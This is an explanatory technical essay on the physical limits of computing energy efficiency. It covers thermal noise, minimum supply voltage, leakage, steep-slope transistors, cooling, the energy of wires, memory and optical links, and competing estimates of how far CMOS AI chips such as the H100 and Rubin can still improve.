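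AI workloads might avoid some of this overhead by leaving errors uncorrected. The H100 completes about 540,000 16-bit operations per tick, so one error per tick would corrupt about one operation in 540,000. If a neural network could tolerate that, the barrier could fall from 64 to 25 kT, a factor of 2.5. Lowering it to 14 kT would raise the factor to 4.6, but roughly one operation in seven would then have an error somewhere in its circuitry.

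A computation that tolerates low precision may not tolerate random bit flips. Rounding a number to four bits changes it slightly, whereas a flipped exponent bit can change it by orders of magnitude, and a flipped bit in the control logic can crash the program. A practical design would probably protect those bits and allow errors only in the least significant digits, which reduces the energy saved. *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* (2011) shows that a switch can use less than kT ln 2 if it is allowed to err often enough, but such a switch is of little use in a computer.

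### The lowest voltage at which logic works

The energy of a signal is proportional to the square of the supply voltage, so the most direct way to approach the noise limit is to lower the voltage. But designers cannot lower it very far because of how the transistor works.

A transistor's channel contains an energy barrier, and the voltage on its gate, the control electrode, raises or lowers that barrier. When the transistor is off, only electrons with enough thermal energy get across. Changing the gate voltage by V changes the barrier by at most eV, where e is the charge of an electron, so the current changes by a factor of at most exp(eV/kT). A tenfold change therefore takes at least

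$$\frac{kT}{e}\ln 10 \approx 60\ \text{mV at 300 K}.$$

A transistor's subthreshold swing S is the voltage it needs for a tenfold change in current, in millivolts per decade. No transistor that works by letting electrons climb a barrier can have a swing below 60 at room temperature, and many have a higher swing because the gate controls the barrier imperfectly.

Logic also needs gates that restore weakened signals. If a small change at the input of a NOT gate produces an even smaller change at its output, a chain of such gates gradually blurs the difference between 0 and 1. Swanson and Meindl calculated the supply voltage at which this starts to happen. Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, use their result, which is equivalent to

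$$V_{\min} = \frac{2kT}{e}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{\ln 10\cdot kT/e}\right).$$

The bracket equals 2 at the ideal swing of 60, which gives a minimum of about 36 mV. The minimum rises to 48 mV at a swing of 90, which is typical of the chips Zhai and colleagues studied. In their simulations, a chain of NOT gates still worked at 48 mV, although the signal inside it had shrunk to less than 30 mV.

Ho and colleagues print this formula without the logarithm. Without it, the formula would give 103 mV for an ideal transistor, but the 36 mV they quote is correct, and they chose their model's voltage range for other reasons.

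Two other calculations agree with the 36 mV. In *Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories*, Freitas, Proesmans and Esposito (2021) modelled a memory cell made of two NOT gates in a loop, in which charge moves one electron at a time. With ideal transistors, the cell starts to have two stable states at a total supply voltage of 2(kT/e) ln 2, or 36 mV. Just above that voltage, noise still flips the bit often. In *The fundamental limit on binary switching energy for terascale integration (TSI)*, Meindl and Davis (2000) found that an ideal NOT gate at its voltage limit transfers a signal energy of kT ln 2. A single-electron signal at 36 mV gives the same energy, since ½eV is then exactly kT ln 2.

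### Why leakage raises the best voltage to about 0.2 V

A chip that works at 48 mV is not necessarily efficient there. As the supply voltage falls below the threshold, the gate voltage at which a transistor properly turns on, the current through a switched-on transistor drops exponentially and every operation takes longer. Meanwhile, all the idle transistors keep leaking. Truesdell, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum-Energy Digital Computing With Steep Subthreshold Swing Tunnel FETs*, model both effects. Leaving out losses in the power supply, their energy for one clock cycle is approximately

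$$E_{\text{cycle}} \approx NCV^2\left(\alpha + \frac{KL}{2}\,10^{-V/S}\right).$$

Here N is the number of transistors, C the capacitance of each gate, α the share of gates that switch in a cycle, L the number of gates in the longest path and K a constant fitted to the technology. The first term is switching energy, which is proportional to V². The second is leakage energy, which grows as the voltage falls because each cycle lasts longer.

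Zhai and colleagues simulated a chain of 50 NOT gates and found that leakage energy overtook switching energy at 180 mV, while total energy was lowest at 200 mV. The most efficient voltage is higher for circuits with longer paths or less activity, because more gates leak for each one that switches. Raising the threshold at these voltages doesn't reduce the leakage energy per operation, because it slows the circuit by the same factor that it cuts the leakage current.

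Lowering the voltage from 0.7 V to 0.2 V would reduce the switching energy twelvefold, but chips don't run at 0.2 V because they would be too slow. *Practical Strategies for Power-Efficient Computing Technologies* (Chang, Frank and colleagues, 2010) reports that the top clock speed of many circuits is roughly proportional to V − 0.25 V. By that rule, a chip designed for 0.7 V would run at 56% of its 0.7 V speed at 0.5 V and at 11% at 0.3 V. Running at 0.3 V would cut the switching energy to about a fifth, but the operator would need nine times as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

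Chang and colleagues at IBM recommended 0.5 V as the best compromise. They calculated that processors at this voltage would be about eight times as efficient as the 1 V chips of the time, with a quarter of the performance for a given chip area. Below 0.5 V, processors become too slow for most uses, and unavoidable small manufacturing differences between transistors matter more. Ho and colleagues cite a similar practical minimum, made up of 0.2 V to keep leakage low and 0.3 V to drive enough current.

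Designers could recover the speed by lowering the threshold, but with a swing of 60, every 60 mV taken off the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten. This is why voltages stopped falling with transistor size. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design, each leaking 10 nanoamperes, would waste 520 W, nearly the H100's whole power budget. In FinFETs, the gate wraps around a raised channel and controls it better. At the leakage Ho and colleagues cite for FinFETs of roughly the 10-nanometre generation, the same number of transistors would waste about 0.01 W.

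That figure shows what is possible when low leakage is the priority. In chips built for speed, designers tend to lower the threshold voltage until leakage takes a noticeable share of the power, and Chang and colleagues found that optimised designs keep leakage and switching energy in a fairly constant ratio. An efficient low-voltage chip would therefore use more silicon than today's accelerators and run it more slowly. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) gives preliminary estimates for chips with a fixed limit on heat per unit area. When that limit is low, the best supply voltage falls to about half the threshold voltage, and the chip does up to 25 times as much work as one at the standard voltage.

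### Transistors meant to beat 60 mV per decade

The 60 mV rule applies to transistors in which electrons climb over a barrier. A transistor that controls its current in another way could switch more abruptly, and would then need less voltage for the same speed and leakage.

In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through a barrier by quantum tunnelling. The gate shifts the energy levels on the two sides of the barrier until they overlap and current can flow. The material that supplies the electrons has none at the highest energies they would normally have, so such electrons can't leak across when the transistor is off. Truesdell and colleagues show that the best supply voltage is proportional to the swing. The minimum energy is also proportional to the swing in their model, because a regulator lowers a fixed battery voltage to the supply voltage and wastes the energy difference. With a lossless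 supply, the minimum energy would be proportional to the square of the swing.

Tunnel transistors tend to carry little current when switched on, so they charge the next wire slowly. *Indium selenides for next-generation low-power computing devices* (2025) describes one made of indium selenide and silicon, with a swing below 60 millivolts per decade and a millionfold difference between its on and off currents. But its on current is only about 0.3 microamperes per micrometre of width, whereas fast silicon transistors carry on the order of a thousand. Defects where two materials meet also let electrons cross in steps when the transistor is off, which adds leakage and raises the swing.

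Negative-capacitance transistors keep the ordinary barrier but add to the gate a layer of ferroelectric material, which has a built-in electric polarisation. In theory, the polarisation responds so strongly that the voltage at the channel changes more than the voltage applied to the gate. *Trap-Enhanced Steep-Slope Negative-Capacitance FETs Using Amorphous Oxide Semiconductors* (2026) reports a swing of 51.5 for such a device, against 86.2 for a comparable ordinary one. This is a small improvement on 60, and would save about a quarter of the switching energy if the supply voltage fell in proportion. The improvement also relies on defects in the oxide channel, and an ultrathin crystalline channel without them is still limited to 60.

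Researchers still disagree about whether negative capacitance causes the measured results. Qin and Li (2024), in *On the negative capacitance in ferroelectric heterostructures*, call the idea contentious and point out that small regions of the ferroelectric flipping their polarisation can also produce a swing below 60 millivolts per decade. In that case the current depends on the transistor's recent history, which is a serious problem for logic. *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor* (2026) cites an argument by Cao and Banerjee that conventional designs can't reliably get below 60. To achieve a swing below 60 and a high ratio of on to off current at room temperature, it proposes a channel whose band gap, the range of energies closed to electrons, changes with the gate voltage.

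The lowest measured values come from other devices. *2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (2025) lists nanowire transistors with a swing below 30 and a tungsten diselenide device with a swing of 2.3. The latter uses impact ionisation, in which fast electrons knock others loose and start an avalanche. Avalanches normally need strong electric fields and therefore high voltages, but the purpose of a low swing is to lower the voltage. As of 2026, all of these remain laboratory devices or models. To replace ordinary transistors, one of them would have to combine a low swing with high current and repeatable behaviour, and be manufacturable by the billion.

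Thermal noise would limit even a perfect switch. Zhai and colleagues found their 200 mV optimum with a swing of 90 mV per decade. Scaling that voltage in proportion to the swing gives about 130 mV for an ideal ordinary transistor and 67 mV for a swing of 30, which is below the 84 mV that a 300-attofarad wire needs against noise. By this rough comparison, a steeper switch could reduce the minimum energy by a factor of about 2.5 before noise became the limit. Fast chips could benefit more because they run far above the minimum. A switch that kept its speed at 0.3 V instead of 0.7 V would use less than a fifth of the switching energy.

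### Whether cooling helps

Thermal noise, the Landauer limit and the ideal swing are all proportional to temperature, so a cold chip could in principle use much weaker signals. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even an ideal one that keeps the chip at temperature T_c multiplies the heat by 300 K/T_c. This cancels the saving for a signal at the noise limit, just as it does for an erased bit:

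$$64\,kT_c \times \frac{300\ \text{K}}{T_c} = 64\,k \times 300\ \text{K},$$

Real refrigerators need more work than ideal ones, so cooling a chip that already operates at either limit would increase its energy use.

For very small switches, even ideal refrigeration increases the total energy used. Zhirnov and colleagues point out that electrons can tunnel through a barrier narrower than about 5 nanometres, so the barrier must be higher than thermal motion alone requires. This extra height doesn't depend on temperature, so cooling doesn't reduce it, but the refrigerator still multiplies the energy needed for it.

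Cooling can still help today's chips, because they run far above the noise limit. At 77 K, the temperature of boiling nitrogen, the ideal swing falls from 60 to 15 mV per decade of current. A transistor with a threshold of 0.3 V can reduce its current by five orders of magnitude at room temperature and, in principle, by almost twenty at 77 K. Designers could therefore lower the threshold and the supply voltage together.

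Suppose, optimistically, that every voltage in the chip fell in proportion to temperature. The supply would fall from 0.7 to 0.18 V, and the switching energy would fall 15-fold. An ideal refrigerator would multiply the remaining energy by 3.9, so the total would be 3.9 times lower than without cooling. If the refrigerator needed three times the ideal work, the total would be only about 1.6 times lower, and the supply voltage would have to fall below about 0.22 V for cooling to save energy.

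Cooling a chip much further brings smaller gains. Imperfections in the silicon create a "band tail" of energy levels inside the band gap, which electrons can use however cold the chip is. *Revised theoretical limit of subthreshold swing in field-effect transistors* (2018) shows that the swing stops falling once kT is smaller than the width of this tail. In *Physics-Based and Closed-Form Model for Cryo-CMOS Subthreshold Swing* (2022), Beckers, Michl and colleagues compared a model of the effect with measurements on commercial transistors down to 4.2 K. They note that the effect sets lower bounds on both the leakage and the supply voltage of cooled CMOS. The refrigerator's multiplier also keeps rising as the temperature falls, reaching 71 at 4.2 K even in the ideal case.

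Colder surroundings lower the minimum energy without a refrigerator, but the reduction is modest anywhere on Earth. A chip that releases its heat into air at 250 K (−23 °C) has limits 17% below those at 300 K.

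## The energy cost of moving data

Charging the wires in a chip probably takes more energy than switching its transistors. Miller (2016), in *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*, cites an estimate that charging a wire about three times as long as a transistor's width takes as much energy as switching the transistor. Nearly every signal travels at least that far. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed about half of a chip's switching power to wires, and they think that share has grown since.

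### Charging a wire

Charging a wire to a voltage V and draining it again turns CV² into heat, as with any CMOS signal. The capacitance C of a wire is its length L times its capacitance per unit length c, so

$$E = cLV^2.$$

On-chip wires have about 2 pF of capacitance per centimetre. Charging a 1 mm wire to 0.7 V therefore takes 0.2 pF × (0.7 V)², or about 98 femtojoules (1 fJ = 10⁻¹⁵ J).

| Wire length | Capacitance | Energy to charge and drain | Average per bit of random data |
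|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 0.02 fF | 0.01 fJ | 0.0025 fJ |
| 1 mm | 200 fF | 98 fJ | 25 fJ |
| 1 cm | 2,000 fF | 980 fJ | 245 fJ |

The last column is lower because a wire uses energy only when its signal changes. In random data, each bit differs from the previous one half the time, and each change dissipates ½CV², so the average is ¼CV² per bit.

The time to charge a wire grows with the square of its length, because both its resistance and its capacitance grow with length. Designers therefore split long wires into short pieces joined by amplifiers called repeaters. Miller cites an estimate that repeaters make up 50 to 80% of the gates on a chip.

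In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gives a figure of about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre for on-chip wires. That is four times the random-data figure for a bare wire, and repeaters may explain part of the difference. Dally compares this with addition, which takes about 1 fJ per bit. Moving a bit 10 micrometres therefore takes as much energy as adding it, and moving it across an H100, which is about 28 mm wide, takes 2,800 times as much.

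### Arithmetic and memory compared

Ho and colleagues collected typical figures of about 150 fJ for an FP16 operation, 600 fJ to send a bit across a chip and 5,000 fJ to read a bit from external memory. This memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. According to Miller, the stored charge holds only about 10 fJ, so nearly all of the 5,000 fJ is used to move the bit to the processor.

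Two recent models of AI workloads give figures for particular GPUs. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses published measurements of the A100 and predicts the energy of whole training and inference runs on single GPUs to within about 4% on average. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) covers the H100. Both GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor.

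| Step | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | 0.70 pJ | 0.52 pJ |
| One bit from the small memory beside the arithmetic units | 1.6 pJ | |
| One bit from the cache that the whole chip shares | 4.7 pJ | |
| One bit from HBM | 13.1 pJ | 11.7 pJ |
| One bit sent to another GPU | 8 pJ | |

The arithmetic figures are well above 150 fJ, probably because they include the clock, control circuits and short wires around the multiplier. On the A100, an operation on zeros still takes 0.37 pJ, although almost nothing in the multiplier changes.

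The memory figures are higher than 5 pJ for a similar reason. Of the A100's 13.1 pJ, the memory stack uses only 4.6 pJ and the GPU itself uses the other 8.5 pJ. Newer stacks use somewhat less energy per bit. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip that runs language models, cites 3.44 pJ for HBM3e. All such figures are approximate. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) notes that measurements on real HBM chips are scarce and shows that the power depends on the data being moved. Ordinary DRAM modules use much more energy per bit than HBM. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) gives values equivalent to 20 pJ per bit for them and 5.5 pJ for the older HBM2.

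*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that a DRAM access uses about 100 times as much energy as an on-chip access, whereas the A100 figures give a ratio of only 8 for the memory beside the arithmetic units. The ratio depends on the size of the on-chip memory, because larger memories have longer wires, which use more energy. Dally gives 5 pJ per word for a kilobyte-sized memory, 50 pJ for a megabyte-sized one and 640 pJ for DRAM.

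The more often a chip reuses the data it fetches, the smaller the share of its energy that goes to moving data. When a language model generates text for one user, the chip reads each weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. On an H100, reading a 16-bit weight takes 16 × 11.7 = 187 pJ, and the two operations take about 1 pJ. If the chip processes 180 users' requests together, it can use each weight 180 times per read, and the arithmetic then takes about as much energy as reading the weights.

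Training reuses data heavily, but moving data within the chip still takes a lot of energy. GPUs multiply large matrices in blocks. A GPU working with blocks of 64 by 64 numbers reads one number from nearby memory for every 64 operations, according to the formula that Karfakis and colleagues use. On the A100, this adds 0.4 pJ per operation, more than half the energy used by the operation itself.

### Why capacitance per length has barely changed

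Shrinking a wire and its surroundings together doesn't change its capacitance per unit length. The surfaces that hold the charge become smaller, but they also move closer together, and the two effects cancel. For a coaxial cable, with an inner conductor of radius a and an outer one of radius b, the formula is

$$c = \frac{2\pi\varepsilon}{\ln(b/a)},$$

where ε describes the insulator between them. Only the ratio b/a matters. A coaxial cable 1 cm thick has about 1.5 pF/cm, according to Miller, and on-chip wires spaced 80 nm apart have about 2 pF/cm. Ho and colleagues found that industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 all stayed near 2 pF/cm, and the 2022 edition expected no decrease in the following 15 years.

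Engineers can reduce capacitance by spacing the wires further apart, but it falls only logarithmically. Raising b/a from 10 to 100 halves the capacitance but makes the cable ten times as wide. Thinner wires also have less capacitance, but their resistance rises by a larger factor, so signals take longer. Replacing silicon dioxide with a better insulator can reduce capacitance by at most a factor of about four, because silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has a constant of 1. Ho and colleagues add that many of the better insulators are too brittle for chip manufacturing.

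The remaining factors are the wire's length and voltage. Smaller transistors shorten the wires between neighbouring gates, but a signal that crosses the whole chip still travels as far as before. The voltage has stopped falling because it must be high enough to switch the transistor at the far end of the wire.

### Shorter paths and computing inside memory

Much of the energy used to read memory depends on how far the data travels. Dally counts 4.8 pJ per bit for a 48 mm round trip on the GPU and another 1.6 pJ for a 16 mm round trip on the memory chip. *RPU* models the energy per bit within an HBM stack as 0.18 pJ for reading the cells, 0.2 pJ for each millimetre of sideways travel and about 0.15 pJ for each layer. A smaller stack with shorter paths would use 1.45 pJ per bit instead of 3.44 but cost 81% more per gigabyte.

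Engineers could also stack memory on top of the processor. If this eliminated all the energy the A100 uses to carry a bit across the GPU, the total energy per bit would fall from 13.1 to 4.6 pJ. The actual saving would be smaller because data would still travel some distance on the processor. The memory would also have to withstand the processor's heat.

Computing inside the memory avoids most of the data movement. In an example from *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), an ordinary server uses 3,000 pJ to move data and 10 pJ to compute with it. Processors built into the memory use 20 pJ to compute but only 150 pJ to move the data, which reduces the total 18-fold. Real hardware has done less well. The paper cites an independent evaluation of UPMEM's memory chips, which contain such processors. The chips used 11 to 20% less energy on some database operations but 58% more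 on others.

Saving energy on memory access also has a limited effect on the whole system's energy efficiency. Karfakis and colleagues compared HBM with GDDR7, a cheaper memory that uses 41% more energy per bit. When a large language model served each user at more than 20 tokens a second, it produced only 12 to 15% more tokens per joule with HBM than with GDDR7.

### Sending data with light

Light can carry a signal without charging a line. A photodetector releases about one electron for each photon it absorbs. However far the light has travelled, it only has to release enough electrons to charge the detector and the transistor connected to it. In Miller's example, the detector, transistor and connecting wire have a total capacitance of 0.3 fF. Charging them to 0.8 V takes about 1,500 electrons, and therefore about 0.2 fJ of light. A 1 cm wire needs almost 5,000 times as much energy.

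Light accounts for only a small part of the energy an optical link uses today. Lasers and modulators waste energy, and the receiver needs circuits to amplify the signal and recover its timing. Other circuits combine many slow streams of data into one fast one. Miller estimates that the timing and combining circuits alone use about 2 pJ per bit. Detectors with very low capacitance could make the amplifiers unnecessary, and many parallel beams sharing one clock could replace most of the other circuits. Miller's goal is a total of 10 fJ per bit at any distance from 1 cm to 10 m.

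Nozaki, Matsuo and colleagues (2019) took a step towards this by connecting optical and electronic devices with a capacitance of only 2 fF. By Miller's reasoning, a detector circuit with that capacitance would need about 1.3 fJ of light to produce a 0.8 V signal, well below the 10 fJ goal.

An optical link that used 10 fJ per bit would use less energy than today's wires over distances above about 0.1 mm. The greatest savings would be between chips, where electrical links use picojoules per bit. Light is less suitable for the dense wiring inside a chip, because optical channels are 0.2 to 3 micrometres wide, while on-chip wires can be 0.08 micrometres apart.

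### Whether physics sets a minimum energy per millimetre

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary wires are already close to a physical limit. A reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt (eV) of energy, which is 39 kT and so in line with the thermal-noise limit. An electron with this energy has a wavelength of about 1 nm, and Cannell takes this as the length of the smallest possible piece of wire, or "tile". If a signal passes from tile to tile and each tile dissipates the energy of one bit, the cost is

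$$1\ \text{eV/nm} = 1.6\times10^{-19}\ \text{J/nm} = 160\ \text{fJ/mm}.$$

Cannell rounds this to 100 fJ/mm and allows for 10 fJ/mm at 100 mV with complex error correction. Measured wire energies are in the same range. Cannell concludes that brains and GPUs, which both consist mostly of wiring, are within about one or two orders of magnitude of the practical limit. He accepts that light and superconducting wires can use less energy, but dismisses them as impractical inside chips.

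*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, objects that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Passing a bit along a row of memories doesn't require erasure either, because each memory can be cleared using the copy in the next one. Cannell replied that the claimed limit applied only to conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that the essay should have said so more consistently.

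That concession leaves open whether the limit holds for conventional wires. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, argues that it doesn't. If a driver raises the voltage at one end of a 0.1 mm wire over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises almost in step. Unlike a row of tiles that copy a bit from one to the next, the parts of the wire never hold different bits, so no bit is erased between them. On this view, CV² determines the energy, and its similarity to Cannell's figure is a coincidence.

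The two explanations give different results at low voltage. At 100 mV, CV² for a 1 mm wire is 2 fJ, a fifth of Cannell's minimum for that voltage. Thermal noise on such a wire is only about 0.14 mV, so it would not need complex error correction.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes a calculation that applies the same test to a thick coaxial cable 100 m long. With 1 W of signal power at one end, the cable turns about 0.9 W into heat and can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, roughly 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure. The calculation leaves out the energy used by the transmitter and receiver, but Cannell's claim was about the wire. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the contest and judged it as a layman, had been sympathetic to Cannell's view but came to think the tile model "likely invalid".

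Thermal noise sets a minimum energy for a voltage signal on a wire, but this minimum does not grow with distance. To meet the H100's error requirement, a wire of any length must store the 250 kT calculated earlier, or about 0.001 fJ. A longer wire has more capacitance, which reduces its voltage noise, so it can use a lower voltage. A 1 mm wire needs about 3 mV and a 1 cm wire about 1 mV. Byrnes gets a similar 0.7 mV from a different noise formula and compares it with the roughly 500 mV that a transistor needs. Squaring that ratio, Byrnes concludes that wires use about a million times more energy than necessary.

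That factor applies only to long wires. A bare 100 nm wire would need about 330 mV to overcome noise, so lowering its voltage from 0.7 V could cut its energy use by less than a factor of five. To save more on the long wires, engineers would need a switch that works at a few millivolts, or a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor. Byrnes describes several candidates, including mechanical switches whose moving part carries the charge of many electrons, so that a small voltage exerts enough force to move it. Byrnes thinks these candidates are physically sound but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

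Cannell's numbers are still a fair guide to conventional chips. At 0.2 V, roughly the most efficient voltage for ordinary transistors, CV² is 8 fJ/mm, close to Cannell's lower figure of 10 fJ/mm. The critics are right that the figure is not a law of physics, because it depends on the voltage that transistors need. It is therefore useful for estimating how far CMOS can improve, but it does not apply to machines that use light, superconductors or a more sensitive switch.

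## How much further CMOS can improve

Ho and colleagues estimated that ordinary chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. In the same year, Frank and Edwards estimated that efficiency can still improve by a factor of between 2 and 12. Both groups accept that thermal noise sets a floor of tens of kT, and both draw on the 2022 edition of the IRDS roadmap. They disagree mainly about how much capacitance a chip must charge each time a bit changes and how far the voltage can fall.

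### How Ho and colleagues reach 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule

Ho and colleagues define a CMOS processor as a digital chip that stores bits as electric charge, discards the energy of its signals and keeps memory separate from logic. FinFETs are included. Optical links, carbon nanotube wires and computing inside memory are not. They then estimate how little energy such a chip could use for one 4-bit operation if its designers cared only about efficiency:

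$$E = Q_S\,N_T + C_L\,L\,N\,V^2.$$

The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, and the second is the energy used to charge wires. Each quantity is given as a range.

| Quantity | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch, Q_S | 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7×10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Transistor switches per operation, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per length, C_L | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm |
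| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

The energy per switch ranges from 7 to 240 kT, a range deliberately set wider than that of earlier published minimums. The low estimate for the number of switches assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier with 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in each operation. The high estimate adds ten times as much control circuitry and assumes that every transistor switches. Each switch charges one wire, so N has the same range as the number of switches.

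Ho and colleagues inferred a wire length of about 240 nm per transistor from the H100's power, clock speed and transistor count. This attributes all 700 W to the wires and assumes 1 V, but attributing half the power to them and assuming 0.7 V gives almost the same length. The length is five times the 48 nm gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring transistor gates) of a 3 nm process, and they assume this ratio will persist. The upper end of the range follows from the 38 nm pitch that the roadmap forecasts for 2037. The lower end follows from a 2.5 nm pitch, which would go with transistor gates about as long as one repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

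At the midpoints, transistors use 5.2×10⁻¹⁷ J per operation and wires use 5.5×10⁻¹⁷ J. Transistors alone would limit efficiency to 1.9×10¹⁶ FP4/J, wires alone to 1.8×10¹⁶, and the two together to about 9×10¹⁵.

The published figure, 4.7×10¹⁵ FP4/J, is about half of that. It is the geometric mean of the results of a Monte Carlo simulation by Ho and colleagues, which repeatedly draws every quantity at random from its range (evenly on a logarithmic scale). It falls below the midpoint value because the total energy is a sum, and the larger term dominates a sum. If the wires take ten times their midpoint energy and the transistors a tenth of theirs, the total is about five times the midpoint total, and the same is true if the two are swapped. Deviations that would cancel in a product therefore increase the sum. The simulation also allows for unknown correlations between the quantities, which widens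 the distribution further.

The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 9×10¹⁴ to 2.4×10¹⁶ FP4/J. The input ranges are judgements, so this spread reflects Ho and colleagues' uncertainty rather than measured variation.

Their paper incorrectly gives the range for wires alone as 1.5×10¹³ to 1.3×10¹⁸ FLOP/J. Those numbers come from multiplying by V, but the model requires V², which gives 2.4×10¹³ to 1.3×10¹⁹ FLOP/J. The error doesn't seem to affect the headline figure. If the simulation had used V, the midpoints would give 3.6×10¹⁵ FLOP/J and the geometric mean would have to be lower than that, but the reported mean is higher.

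Two of the assumptions look generous. The first is the voltage range. Almost 40% of the simulated voltages are below 0.2 V, where the circuits Zhai and colleagues simulated lose more energy to leakage than they save in switching. Raising the bottom of the range to 0.2 V lowers the midpoint result from 9×10¹⁵ to 6×10¹⁵, a small change next to a standard deviation of five. Ho and colleagues list leakage at low voltage as something to model better.

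The other assumption is about memory. The model's wire lengths describe the arithmetic circuits, and it has no separate term for fetching data. At the 3.44 pJ per bit cited earlier for recent HBM, reading a 4-bit number takes 14 pJ, while an operation at the estimated limit takes 0.2 fJ. A chip at that limit would have to use each number about 65,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the reading. Unless memory also improved greatly, the limit would apply only to the part of the chip that does arithmetic.

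Others have used the estimate loosely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, applies the 4-bit limit of 5×10¹⁵ FLOP/J to computing in general, although the 16-bit limit is a sixteenth of that. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* instead underestimates the achievable efficiency. It cites Ho and colleagues in support of its 100 fJ floor, which is some 500 times the minimum they calculated.

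### Headroom from the chips of 2026

The 207-fold headroom that Ho and colleagues report compares their limit with the H100's efficiency at 16 bits. Their limit was for 4-bit operations, which the H100 doesn't support, so they converted it by assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which lowers the limit to 2.9×10¹⁴ FP16/J, or 207 times the H100's 1.4×10¹² FP16/J.

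Rubin does have 4-bit arithmetic, so the conversion is no longer necessary. The table uses NVIDIA's dense speeds and 1,800 W per GPU.

| Format | Limit, with the square rule (FLOP/J) | Rubin (FLOP/J) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.9×10¹⁴ | 2.2×10¹² | 130 |
| FP8 | 1.2×10¹⁵ | 9.7×10¹² | 120 |
| FP4 | 4.7×10¹⁵ | 1.9×10¹³ | 240 |

If the square rule held, every row would show the same headroom. Rubin gains a factor of 4.4 from 16 to 8 bits, slightly more than the rule predicts, but only a factor of 2 from 8 to 4 bits. A 4-bit multiplier is so small that other circuits probably use most of the energy, including those that add up the products, usually at higher precision.

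The FP4 row gives the cleanest comparison because it needs no conversion. The headroom there is about 240, or 310 if the GPU draws 2.3 kilowatts. This is more than Ho and colleagues found for the H100, a chip four years older, because the square rule converts the H100's efficiency to 2.3×10¹³ FP4/J, which is higher than Rubin's real 4-bit circuits achieve. At 16 bits, the headroom has shrunk from 207 to 130.

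### Why Frank and Edwards find so much less

On the roadmap Frank and Edwards use, the energy of a logic node, meaning the output of one gate and everything it has to charge, falls only by a factor of 2 between 2022 and 2037. They think perhaps another factor of 4 is available before thermal noise becomes a problem, for a total of 8. Elsewhere in the talk they give a range of 2 to 12, depending on how far designers can lower the voltage.

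Their charts give node energies for several cases, so their analysis can be compared with the other one step by step. The last row multiplies the midpoint values of Ho and colleagues by six because an output that drives three simple gates, each with two transistors, switches six transistors.

| Case | Energy per node (aJ = 10⁻¹⁸ J) | Gain over 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, 2022 | 490 | 1 |
| Roadmap, 2037, at about 0.6 V | 240 | 2 |
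| The 2037 node at 0.245 V | 40 | 12 |
| The 2037 node at the best voltage for very low power | 10 | 50 |
| Ho and colleagues' midpoints, at 0.245 V | 2.2 | 220 |

Voltage accounts for a factor of 6. The roadmap keeps it near 0.6 V, and lowering it to 0.245 V divides V² by 6. That voltage is the midpoint of the range Ho and colleagues chose and, by coincidence, the one Frank and Edwards use for their main comparison. Fast chips all run at higher voltages. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* argues that meeting AI's energy demand will take a "revolutionary new transistor" that works below 300 mV at an acceptable speed.

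At equal voltage, the two estimates still differ by a factor of 18 because their capacitances differ. The node in Frank and Edwards's analysis has about 670 attofarads (aF), while the midpoints of Ho and colleagues imply 6 aF for each transistor and its wire, or 36 aF for six. Today's hardware is much closer to the larger figure. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) calculates from quantum mechanics that the gate of a single state-of-the-art transistor has a capacitance of about 64 aF and takes 30 to 50 attojoules to switch. Six such gates have a total capacitance of nearly 400 aF, not counting wiring.

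Frank and Edwards attribute a factor of 30 to 40 in a node's energy to overheads from stray capacitance inside the cell, wires, the number of gates driven and the extra width that transistors need to drive them. They expect this overhead to persist, whereas Ho and colleagues assume it will shrink along with the transistor. Their midpoint wire length of 49 nm corresponds to a gate pitch of about 10 nm, a quarter of the roadmap's forecast for 2037, and their midpoint capacitance per length is a third of a value that has hardly changed in 15 years.

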